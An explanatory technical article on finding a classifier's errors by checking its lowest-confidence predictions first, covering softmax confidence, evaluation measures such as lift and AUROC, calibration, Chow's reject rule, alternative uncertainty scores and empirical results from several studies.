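# Finding model errors by low confidence, and the errors this misses

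## Choosing which predictions to check

Confidence-based error finding helps locate mistakes made by a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and output the class with the highest. The method uses that highest probability, called the model's confidence, as a rough guide to which predictions to check. A person checks the predictions with the lowest confidence first. This requires no second model or extra training because the classifier already computes the probabilities.

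Suppose a company has fine-tuned a language model to sort customer messages into billing, delivery and cancellation. (Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of a particular task.) The model has labelled 10,000 new messages, 800 of them wrongly. The company doesn't know this, because the only way to check a label is for someone to read the message. Its staff have time to read 500 messages, so they must choose which ones.

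The figures are invented, but the situation is common. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models for customer support, one task is to pick exactly one of 27 intents. Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' requests, has 77. Small fine-tuned models still often beat much larger prompted ones at this kind of classification, although the gap is shrinking (Cook and Song, 2026, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*). Reading a customer message takes perhaps a minute, but other labels take far more work. Several annotators typically cross-check each label, and fields such as medical diagnosis require specialist knowledge (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*). When a model looks for vulnerabilities in code, the checker may have to be a security analyst (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026, *Test Case Selection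 for Deep Neural Networks*).

### From logits to confidence

For each input, the last layer of the classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. With logits z₁ to zₙ for n classes, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

and the confidence is the largest of these probabilities, which is why the literature also calls it the maximum softmax probability. For a message complaining of a charge for a parcel that never came, the calculation might run as follows.

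| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.64 |
| Delivery | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.32 |
| Cancellation | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to 38.2, and 24.5 divided by 38.2 is 0.64. The model predicts billing with a confidence of 0.64.

Only the gaps between logits affect the confidence, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change it. Because the exponential magnifies those gaps, increasing the billing logit from 3.2 to 5.2 would raise the confidence to 0.93. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set up this probability as the standard baseline for detecting errors. They attribute many confident wrong predictions to the exponential's fast growth. Confidence also cannot fall below one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.33 for three classes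 and 0.013 for 77, so a value that is low for one set of labels may be high for another.

### The same score from a generative model

A generative language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so it has no separate logit for a label such as "billing". The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Some of the total probability always goes to text that is not a label, such as an opening "The category is". Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, therefore divide the probability of each permitted label by the sum over all permitted labels.

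Suppose the model assigns 0.42 to "billing", 0.14 to "delivery" and 0.04 to "cancellation", with the other 0.40 going to other text. The three labels sum to 0.60, so the normalised confidence in "billing" is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. For another message, the model might again assign 0.42 to "billing" but only 0.015 to the other two labels together. The raw score is the same, but the normalised confidence is now 0.97.

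How much normalising helps depends on the model. Xie and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the small model Gemma-3-4B on news articles, raw probabilities gave 0.43, which is below the chance level of 0.5, and normalised probabilities gave 0.72. For GLM-4-9B, the two figures were nearly equal. Normalising made the results slightly worse in two of the twenty combinations of model and classification task, so the paper's claim that normalising is consistently better is a little too strong.

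When labels span several tokens, a program that reads only the first token may be unable to distinguish them. In a film-review task that Cook and Song use, for example, "very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token. Cook and Song therefore arrange the labels in a tree and score each complete path. Replacing labels with single letters is quicker and ranks errors about as well, but average accuracy fell from 72% to 67% for plain-text answers.

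All this requires access to token probabilities, which some hosted models do not offer. Without them, one can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, or run it repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. In Cook and Song's comparison, which used models without task-specific fine-tuning, both methods were clearly worse than label probabilities. A correct answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 76% of the time with label probabilities, 59 to 66% with stated confidence, and 57% with ten repeated samples.

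Typed decision models, another option since September 2026, return a probability for each permitted answer and generate no text. They may add little for a company that already has a fine-tuned generative model. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, cites a comparison in which label probabilities read from a fine-tuned generative model ranked answers almost as well as a dedicated decision model, with no significant difference. Decision models' responses also contain a field labelled "confidence", which Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found to be a fixed rescaling of the top probability in the open models he audited. A value of 0.8 in that field does not mean a probability of 0.8, so the number to use is the top probability itself.

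### Checking from the bottom

With a score in hand, the procedure is short:

1. Run the classifier on every message and store the predicted class.
2. Store the confidence of each prediction.
3. Sort the predictions from lowest confidence to highest.
4. Have a person read the messages from the low end, record the right class, and go on until a stopping point.

It is probably wise to hide the predicted class until the reader has chosen one. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) cites evidence that wrong model outputs can mislead even expert readers.

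The stopping point can be a threshold or a budget. A threshold is a confidence below which every prediction goes to a person. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe a rule for software that accepts the top answer if its probability reaches the threshold and otherwise escalates to a person or a stronger model. This suits messages that arrive one at a time, since each can go to staff or not without waiting for the rest. The drawback is that a threshold doesn't limit how many predictions people must review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), on a system that classifies photographs of industrial surfaces, reports a threshold of 0.90 that sent 237 of 270 predictions to human review. The model had made two errors, both among the 14 predictions below 0.60, so the other 223 reviews found no errors.

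A budget instead fixes the number of checks. If the budget is 500 messages, the threshold is the confidence of the 500th message when they are sorted from least to most confident. Asgari and colleagues use a budget of 200 checks in their main experiments, and repeat them with budgets from 50 to 800. They prefer absolute numbers to percentages because expert time is limited, whatever the size of the dataset. The same sorted list works for any budget, so a company that finds more time can continue down it. The list is less useful when scores are coarse. Ten repeated samples can only give confidence in steps of 10%, which leaves large groups of tied predictions in no useful order.

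Error finding is easy to confuse with two other uses of the confidence score, abstaining and choosing training data. A system that abstains acts on its confident answers and withholds the rest, and it is judged by the accuracy of the answers it gives. Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, trace this to the "reject option" of Chow (1970) and the later theory of selective classification. When the score is used to choose training data, people label the uncertain examples so that the next version of the model can learn from them, and the choice is judged by how good that version is. Examples that serve one goal may not serve another. If the low-confidence end of the list holds fifty nearly identical messages that the model labelled wrongly, reading them all finds fifty errors, but the last forty may improve the next model very little.

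### Measuring the result

If the 500 checks find 200 of the model's 800 errors, the yield, the share of checked predictions that are wrong, is 200/500, or 40%. Many papers call this precision. The recall, the share of all the model's errors that the checks find, is 200/800, or 25%. Random sampling has an expected yield equal to the overall error rate, here 8%, so 500 random checks would find about 40 errors. Lift is the ratio of the two yields, here 40%/8%, or 5.

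Yield cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 12.5 when the error rate is 8%, or 3.3 when it is 30%. This makes lifts hard to compare between models with very different error rates. Recall is also limited when there are more errors than checks, to 62.5% in this example. Li and colleagues account for this by dividing the number of errors found by the number of checks or the number of errors, whichever is smaller. In practice nobody knows that there are 800 errors, so calculating recall or lift requires an estimate from a random audit, which is a check of predictions drawn at random.

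AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the whole ordering, while yield, recall and lift describe a single cutoff in the list. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, the same quantity as in the comparisons of generative models above. Suppose three correct predictions have confidence 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.50. The correct prediction has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

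AUROC does not depend on the error rate, so it doesn't show how many errors a checker will find. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the yield averaged over all levels of recall. A random ordering scores about the error rate on this measure. Their simple 2016 classifier was wrong on 12% of film reviews. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for random order.

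An AUROC can measure how well a model classifies cases or how well its confidence separates right from wrong predictions. Weisser and Lukassen tested models on 317 combinations of a chatbot message and a brand, where the task was to spot customers about to leave. The language model Qwen3.8-27B had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning the chance that a message from a leaving customer gets a higher "leaving" probability than another message. This measures classification and does not directly measure how well confidence identifies errors. A few errors had high confidence, so a company that wanted 95% accuracy could act on only the most confident 59% of predictions.

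Software testers often score an ordering by its average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is higher when errors come earlier. If a list of ten predictions has errors in first and third place, its APFD is 0.85, while a random order averages 0.5. APFD is useful for comparing confidence with similar measures, such as the margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities) and the entropy (how widely the probabilities spread). For a language model fine-tuned to sort news articles, Li and colleagues found that all three scored within 0.001 of each other, so the more elaborate formulas offered no real advantage on that task.

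The 59% above is a point on a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions that a system accepts without a check, and risk is the error rate among them. In the running case, accepting everything means 100% coverage and 8% risk. Setting aside the 500 messages with the lowest confidence leaves 600 errors in 9,500, or 95% coverage and 6.3% risk. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports 79% coverage and 5.3% risk at a threshold of 0.80 for a detector of AI-written peer reviews. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that the curve depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks errors, so a more accurate model starts with a lower curve even if its confidence ranks errors no better.

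Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. If a model's average confidence on 1,000 messages is 0.90 and it is right on 820 of them, it is overconfident by 0.08. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the size of this gap across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A well-calibrated model can still be poor at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. When Cook and Song had models state their confidence on a five-step verbal scale after answering, the calibration error was 0.15, better than the 0.22 from label probabilities, but the AUROC, which measures ranking, was much worse, at 0.64 against 0.76.

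Bernhardt and colleagues show the difference between calibration and ranking by simulating two classifiers that make identical predictions. The first classifier's confidence equals its true chance of being right, anywhere from 0 to 1. The second has the same confidence values squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45 respectively, but both have an AUROC of 0.82. Checking the 500 least confident predictions would therefore select the same ones from either classifier. Checking every prediction with confidence below 0.8 would cover about four fifths of the first classifier's predictions and none of the second's.

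## Why low confidence goes with error

Suppose a classifier's probabilities were correct, so that 64% of all messages just like the parcel complaint concerned billing. A prediction of "billing" with confidence 0.64 would then be wrong with probability 0.36. In general, a prediction with confidence c would be wrong with probability 1 − c. Checking the least confident predictions first would therefore find, on average, at least as many errors as checking the same number of predictions chosen any other way.

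### The ideal case

The expected number of errors in any set of predictions is the sum of 1 − c over the set, where c is each prediction's confidence. This holds even if the errors are not independent, because expected values always add. If a set of k predictions includes one with confidence 0.9 and leaves out one with 0.6, swapping the two raises the expected number of errors found by 0.3 without changing the set's size. Such swaps remain possible until the set consists of the k predictions with the lowest confidence, so no other set of that size has a higher expected number of errors.

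Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 messages have a confidence of 0.60 and the other 9,000 have about 0.956. The model then makes about 800 errors, 400 in each group. Reading 500 messages from the low-confidence group finds 200 errors on average, five times as many as reading 500 random messages would. The high-confidence group still contains about 400 errors because it is nine times as large.

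C. K. Chow proved a version of this result in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (IEEE Press, 1977) reprints the proof along with Chow's better-known 1970 paper. Chow's machine could either name a character or reject it. To make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate, it should reject a character when its highest class probability falls below a threshold set by that rate. In the 1970 paper, rejected characters are rescanned or inspected manually, so rejecting a character is much like sending a prediction to a checker.

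Chow's 1970 paper also gives the threshold that minimises total cost. If an undetected error costs Wₑ, a rejection Wᵣ and a correct answer W꜀, the machine should reject whenever confidence is below 1 − t, where

t = (Wᵣ − W꜀) / (Wₑ − W꜀)

If a correct label takes no staff time, a wrong one wastes 20 minutes of it, and reading a message takes one minute, then t is 0.05 and staff should read every message with confidence below 0.95. t is also the rate at which further rejections remove errors, so the first checks find the most errors and later ones find fewer. With n classes, confidence is at least 1/n, so in the ideal case the expected yield of even the first checks cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, or 50% with two classes.

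*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves the same rule for a fixed coverage, which amounts to a fixed budget of checks. They write that they knew of no earlier formal definition of this problem, though Chow's 1957 criterion is the same problem for plain error counts. Their proof is more general because it allows some errors to count more than others. It also holds for any given classifier, provided the ranking follows the true expected loss of that classifier's predictions.

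When some errors are worse than others, the order in which predictions should be checked can change substantially. Suppose that missing a cancellation counts as a loss of 10 and any other mistake as a loss of 1, and that the model predicts "billing" for two messages. For the first, the probabilities of billing, delivery and cancellation are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.05 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.55. For the second, they are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, so the expected loss is 0.39 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.49. A checker should see the first message before the second, even though the model is more confident in its prediction for the first.

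Uncertainty sampling in machine learning uses the same ordering. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, wanted to train a classifier for rare news topics without labelling hundreds of thousands of headlines. Their program picked four headlines whose probability of belonging to the topic was close to 0.5, which is the lowest possible confidence with two classes. It then had them labelled, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In the best case, this cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 500. Lewis and Gale compare the method to training on misclassified examples, except that without labels the classifier has to estimate which examples those are.

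In the ideal case, the model outputs the true probability of each class. If the text of a message determines its class, that class has a true probability of 1, so the model always labels the message correctly. It makes errors only on messages that could belong to more than one class. In practice, classifiers also make many errors on clear messages because their probabilities are wrong, and the proof does not cover these errors.

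Many of them should still occur at low confidence. In the parcel example, the logit for billing exceeds the one for delivery by 0.7, so an error of 0.8 in that gap is enough to change the prediction. If the gap were 5, only a much larger error could change it. If small errors in the logits are more common than large ones, wrong predictions should be concentrated where the top logits are nearly tied. How far this holds for a particular model has to be measured, and fine-tuning can weaken the pattern by pushing wrong answers to high confidence too.

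### Ranking and calibration

Bernhardt and colleagues' simulation showed that poor calibration need not affect which predictions are checked when the number of checks is fixed. A poorly calibrated model can even rank every error below every correct prediction. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.99 to each of its 9,200 correct predictions and 0.98 to each of its 800 wrong ones. It is overconfident by about 0.07 on average, but its AUROC is 1, and all of its 500 least confident predictions are errors.

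Another model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.92 and is right 92% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. Its predictions are all tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and checking 500 of them finds about 40 errors, the same as random sampling.

This doesn't contradict the optimality proof, which requires the right probability for each message, or at least the right ranking of messages by probability. Calibration is a weaker condition. Among predictions with confidence 0.92, some may have a 50% chance of being right and others nearly 100%, as long as 92% are right overall.

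Franc and colleagues call a score a "proper uncertainty score" if it is always higher for a prediction with a higher expected cost. Any such score leads to the same optimal choice once the threshold is adjusted. So when all errors cost the same, squaring the true probabilities of error or taking their logarithms does not change which messages staff read. A threshold based on costs also requires knowing which side of it each probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 makes no difference to the decision.

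Miscalibration harms the ranking when it differs between classes. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.10 too high when it predicts billing but accurate when it predicts delivery. A billing prediction at 0.85 is then right 75% of the time and a delivery prediction at 0.80 is right 80% of the time, so sorting by confidence puts them in the wrong order. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Setting these thresholds requires labelled examples from every class.

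### Margin, entropy and the Gini score

Confidence uses only the highest probability. The margin also uses the second highest, while entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and the Gini score, 1 − Σ pₖ², use all the probabilities. A small margin, high entropy or a high Gini score suggests an error. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Gini score for testing neural networks and explained it as the chance that two random draws from the model's probabilities give different classes.

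With two classes, all four scores rank predictions in the same order. If the higher probability is c, the other is 1 − c.

- The margin is 2c − 1, which rises with c.
- The Gini score is 1 − c² − (1 − c)² = 2c(1 − c). Its derivative, 2 − 4c, is negative whenever c is above 0.5.
- The entropy has the derivative ln((1 − c)/c), which is also negative above 0.5.

For a yes-or-no classifier, higher confidence always means a larger margin, a lower Gini score and a lower entropy, so it makes no difference which of the four measures is used.

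With three classes, they can disagree. Take prediction A, with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and prediction B, with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26.

| Score | A | B | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.48 | B |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.22 | A |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.05 | B |
| Gini score | 0.51 | 0.63 | B |

If these are the true probabilities, A is wrong half the time and B 52% of the time, so B should come first. The margin puts A first because it ignores the third class. Entropy and the Gini score can also misrank predictions. Both rank a prediction with probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0 as safer than one with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, although the first is more likely to be wrong.

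If a classifier's probabilities are correct, the Gini score is the error rate it would have if it drew its answer at random from them. A classifier that outputs its top class instead has an error rate of 1 − c, so confidence is the right score for it. When the probabilities are wrong, this argument no longer applies, and one of the other scores may work better on a given task.

In practice the differences tend to be small. Li and colleagues got near-identical results for news articles, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found much the same with the distance between a model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, which gives the same order as entropy. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) point out that entropy and the Gini score signal no risk when a model is wrong but nearly certain. Confidence and the margin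 share this weakness.

Dadalto and colleagues' score uses known errors to learn a weight for each pair of classes. If a model often confuses billing with delivery, moderate probabilities for both can count as a stronger warning than the same probabilities for billing and cancellation. The ordinary Gini score is the special case where all the weights are equal. On image classifiers, the learned score did best in 11 of 20 experiments on one measure, the share of errors the system accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions. AUROC was similar for all the methods. Learning the weights took hundreds to a few thousand labelled examples, and part of the method's appeal is that it otherwise needs none.

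All the scores that need no training take very little computation. Feng and colleagues ordered 10,000 images of handwritten digits in 0.45 seconds with a small network. A competing method, which tracks how strongly each input activates every neuron, took more than nine hours. A language model runs far more slowly than a digit classifier, but the company has to run it anyway to label its messages. The only extra work is to store and sort 10,000 numbers, whereas reading 500 messages at a minute each takes over eight hours.

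### Temperature can change the order

A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

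The order of the predictions can change, however. If p₁ is the highest probability at temperature 1, the confidence at temperature T is

c(T) = 1 / (1 + Σ (pⱼ/p₁)^(1/T))

where the sum runs over the other classes. With two classes, the sum has a single term, which always falls as the original confidence rises, so the order stays the same at any temperature. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes this for questions with two options.

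*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example of rescaling a language model's stated confidence. On medical exam questions, with each answer treated as either correct or incorrect, the best temperature was about 48. Rescaling squeezed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62 but did not change the risk-coverage curve.

With three or more classes, the sum has several terms, which respond differently to temperature. At T = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The confidence of A becomes 0.25/0.4902, or 0.51, and that of B becomes 0.2304/0.3656, or 0.63. A has replaced B as the riskier prediction, a change that occurs at a temperature of about 0.87. Lowering the temperature gives the strongest rival class more weight relative to the other rivals, and A's strongest rival has a high probability.

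Correcting overconfidence normally requires a temperature above 1, and this too can reverse the order of two predictions ranked by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives two sets of logits, (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.58 and 0.51 at T = 1, but 0.41 and 0.43 at T = 3. The paper argues that this matters only for a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose confidences are exactly equal at the chosen temperature. That seems too strong, because two predictions change places at the temperature where their confidences are equal, and any pair that crosses once between T = 1 and the chosen temperature ends up in a new order.

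It is less clear whether the new order is better. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) offers some indirect evidence that it can be. The paper builds sets of labels that contain the right one with high probability. Temperature scaling made these sets smaller, which the paper attributes to a better ordering across inputs. A company with a few hundred labelled messages can compare the AUROC before and after scaling.

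### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

According to Franc and colleagues, using a neural network's top output to decide what to reject goes back to work in 1990 by LeCun and colleagues, who also tried the gap between the two highest outputs. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel made the top output the standard baseline by testing it in the same way on a range of tasks and asking others to compare new methods with it. Dadalto and colleagues still used it as a baseline in 2023.

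Their text classifiers were small even for the time. The one for film reviews averaged word vectors and applied a linear classifier, and the largest was a three-layer recurrent network with 128 neurons per layer. These are the results for detecting the classifiers' errors:

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), 2 classes | 11.9% | 82% | 36% | 74% |
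| Newsgroup posts, 15 classes | 7.3% | 89% | 42% | 53% |
| Reuters news, 6 classes | 2.5% | 89% | 35% | 77% |
| Reuters news, 40 classes | 7.6% | 91% | 45% | 62% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.7% | 96% | 51% | 71% |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 89% | 53% | 69% |

On every task, the area under the precision-recall curve was well above the error rate, which is roughly the area a random ordering would give. The AUROC was lowest for film reviews.

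The last column can't by itself show that the probabilities are misleading when read on their own, though Hendrycks and Gimpel take it as a sign that they are. In the ideal example with 800 errors, every probability is true, yet the wrong predictions have a mean confidence of 0.78 because half of them come from the large confident group. A perfectly calibrated two-class model that is wrong 12% of the time can have a mean confidence anywhere from 0.50 to 0.88 on its errors, and the 74% for film reviews is well inside that range. The paper's better evidence is that a classifier trained on handwritten digits gave random noise a confidence of 91%.

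## How many more errors it finds than random sampling

In the running example, checking 500 random messages finds about 40 of the company's 800 errors. The standard deviation is about 6, so most random samples would contain between 28 and 52 errors. Checking the 500 messages the model is least confident about finds 200.

Staff then read 2.5 messages for each error they find, compared with 12.5 under random sampling. Finding 200 errors by random sampling would mean reading about 2,500 messages. At a minute each, that would take nearly 42 hours instead of just over eight. Correcting 200 errors reduces the error rate across all the labels only from 8% to 6%, and correcting 40 would reduce it to 7.6%.

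### Why lift has a ceiling

Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate, however good the ranking is, because the yield can't exceed 100%. The limit is 12.5 in the company's case and 2.5 for a model that is wrong 40% of the time.

The budget sets another limit. If there are N predictions and M errors, and B checks find F of the errors, then

lift = (F/B) / (M/N) = (F/M) / (B/N)

The last expression is the recall divided by the share of predictions checked. Recall can't exceed 100% either, so lift can't exceed N/B. Someone who reads a fifth of the messages can find at most five times as many errors as random sampling would, and the order makes no difference to someone who reads them all.

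The table shows how lift shrinks in the pool where 1,000 messages have a confidence of 0.60, the other 9,000 have about 0.956, and each group contains 400 errors.

| Checks | Errors found by low confidence | Errors found at random | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 40 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 444 | 160 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 578 | 400 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
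| 10,000 | 800 | 800 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Lift stays at 5 for the first 1,000 checks only because those messages all have the same confidence. In a real list, confidence rises from one message to the next, so lift usually starts to fall sooner.

Lift is an average over all the checks so far, so it is a poor guide to when to stop. After 2,000 checks it is still 2.8, but the second 1,000 checks found only 44 errors, a yield of 4.4%. If a check is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above 5%, as in the earlier cost example, staff should stop after the first 1,000. Switching to random sampling at that point wouldn't help, because a random sample of the unread messages would also yield 4.4%.

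### Seventeen fine-tuned code models

Asgari and colleagues measured the gain over random sampling for 17 fine-tuned language models that classify computer code. Three models predict whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing (clone detection), five predict whether C code contains a vulnerability, and nine detect technical debt, meaning maintenance problems that developers have left in the code. The models range from CodeBERT, with hundreds of millions of parameters, to CodeLLaMA, with 7 billion. The study is from 2026, but the base models all predate 2025.

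The study is a replication. Earlier work had tested ways of selecting predictions to check mostly on image classifiers, and Asgari and colleagues wanted to know whether the findings held for code. They combined 12 selection strategies with seven scores, including confidence, and added plain random sampling. With 30 runs for each combination and model, that made 43,350 experiments for each budget. These are the errors found in 200 checks by random sampling and by two strategies that use confidence:

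| Task | Average error rate | Random sampling | DeepEST | RHC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 20% | 40.6 | 76.3 | 83.4 |
| Technical debt | 40% | 79.8 | 101.8 | 101.9 |
| Vulnerability detection | 38% | 77.0 | 94.8 | 92.1 |

The lift is about 2 for clone detection, 1.3 for technical debt and 1.2 for vulnerability detection. The gains on the last two tasks are small largely because the models have high error rates. When a model is wrong 38% of the time, no method can have a lift above 2.6. Vulnerability detection also has only two classes, so in the ideal case 200 checks would find at most about 100 errors on average, and DeepEST found 95.

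The confidence score is a rough fit for the technical debt task. Most of these models can assign several labels to the same piece of code, but the score is the probability of only the most likely label, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the others. An adaptive strategy found 126 errors on this task using a different score, which compares the model's internal representation of an input with those of its training examples.

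The counts that Asgari and colleagues label as medians look like means. Based on the accuracies of the three clone-detection models, 200 random checks should find about 49, 2 and 69 errors. The mean of those numbers is 40, close to the reported 40.6, while the median is 49.

The improvement over random sampling varies widely between models, which the average doesn't show. For RHC sampling in clone detection, the reported spread across the three models is only about 4 errors, which implies that it found around 80 for each. That is about 40 times as many as random sampling would find for the model that is wrong 1% of the time, but only about 1.2 times as many for the model that is wrong 34% of the time.

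### Sampling by risk

DeepEST and RHC sampling do not simply take the 200 least confident predictions. They draw predictions at random but give riskier ones a higher chance of selection, with risk defined as 1 minus confidence. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, describe both designs. RHC sampling, named after the statisticians Rao, Hartley and Cochran, works as follows:

1. Divide all the predictions at random into as many equal groups as there are checks.
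2. Within each group, draw one prediction, with chances proportional to risk.

With 10,000 messages and 500 checks, each group has 20 messages. In the two-level pool, a typical group contains two messages with confidence 0.60 and 18 with confidence 0.956. Each of the two has a risk of 0.40, nine times that of the others, so it is nine times as likely to be drawn. Across all 500 groups, about 44% of the draws are low-confidence messages, and the checks find about 100 errors. Random sampling would find 40 and strict ranking 200.

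DeepEST picks its first prediction at random. For each later draw, it either favours predictions whose risk is above a threshold or picks uniformly from all that remain. The uniform draws let it sample confident predictions too, but it finds fewer errors than it could without them.

If confidence ranks errors well, taking the 200 with the lowest confidence should find more errors than either design. So the figures for the code models probably understate how many errors strict ranking could find, especially for the more accurate models.

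The error counts may also depend on implementation details. A simpler strategy in the same study uses the same confidence scores and also draws predictions in proportion to risk, but it found only 44 errors in clone detection. With 415,416 pairs of code to choose from, the two strategies should find nearly the same number of errors. The difference may come from how the programs turn confidence into risk, so the other strategy's 83 errors may not be typical of this kind of sampling.

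Across all tasks and budgets, confidence and the margin ranked best on average among the seven scores for finding errors. Larger budgets found more errors, with diminishing returns, and the order of the strategies stayed largely the same from 50 to 800 checks.

### Strict ranking on text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, tested strict ranking with a budget of 500 checks. They count the errors found up to each position in the list, add up these counts over the first 500 positions, and divide by the same sum for a perfect list. If there are at least 500 errors and the yield stays constant, the result equals the yield. Otherwise, it gives extra weight to errors near the top.

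| Text classifier | Error rate | Random order | Lowest confidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 19.7% | 0.169 | 0.496 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 24.5% | 0.252 | 0.522 |
| News articles, convolutional network | 8.5% | 0.097 | 0.481 |
| News articles, transformer | 9.7% | 0.074 | 0.487 |

The scores for random order should match the error rates but don't, which suggests that these scores are noisy. Dividing the scores for confidence order by the error rates gives a steadier estimate of lift, between 2 and 2.5 for film reviews and between 5 and 6 for news articles.

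Confidence scored near 0.5 on all four, and the lift was higher for news articles only because random sampling found fewer errors there. The 200-check results for code models are similar, with yields from 38% to 51%. So for classifiers with few classes and a small budget, a rough guess at the lift is 0.4 to 0.5 divided by the error rate, which gives 5 to 6 for the company. This pattern comes from a handful of experiments, and it can fail if the model makes most of its errors with high confidence.

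The yield can be higher when there are more classes, because confidence can then fall well below 0.5. On images from 100 classes, one of Liu and colleagues' networks had an error rate of 22% and a score of 0.79 for checking the least confident predictions first.

### DeepGini and plain confidence

Software testers often start with the tests that exercise the most lines of code. Researchers adapted this idea to neural networks by favouring inputs that activate many neurons, a property they call neuron coverage. Feng and colleagues proposed the Gini score, under the name DeepGini, as a better alternative that needs less computation.

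On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the Gini score reached an APFD of 0.984, on a scale that Feng and colleagues adjusted so that a perfect order scores 1. The coverage methods scored at most 0.66, and some did worse than random order. One problem is that, under one common definition of coverage, just 22 images activated every neuron that the whole set did, so coverage was little help in ordering the other 9,978.

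This comparison showed that the model's probabilities were useful, but not that the Gini score was better than plain confidence. Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared the two in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, as part of a larger replication. They trained 32,200 models, repeated each experiment 100 times, and tested 39 ways of ordering inputs. The table gives average APFD on ordinary test data, where random order scores 50%.

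| Task | Confidence | Gini score | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.22% | 98.22% | 97.35% |
| Images of clothing | 86.42% | 86.35% | 83.71% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 70.81% | 70.89% | not tested |
| Film reviews | 73.52% | 73.52% | 60.38% |

Weiss and Tonella confirmed that the Gini score beats neuron coverage, but found no significant difference between it and confidence. On film reviews the two give identical results, as they must when there are only two classes. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times with different neurons switched off, has a better theoretical basis as a measure of uncertainty, but on film reviews it took 364 seconds instead of 3 and ranked errors much worse.

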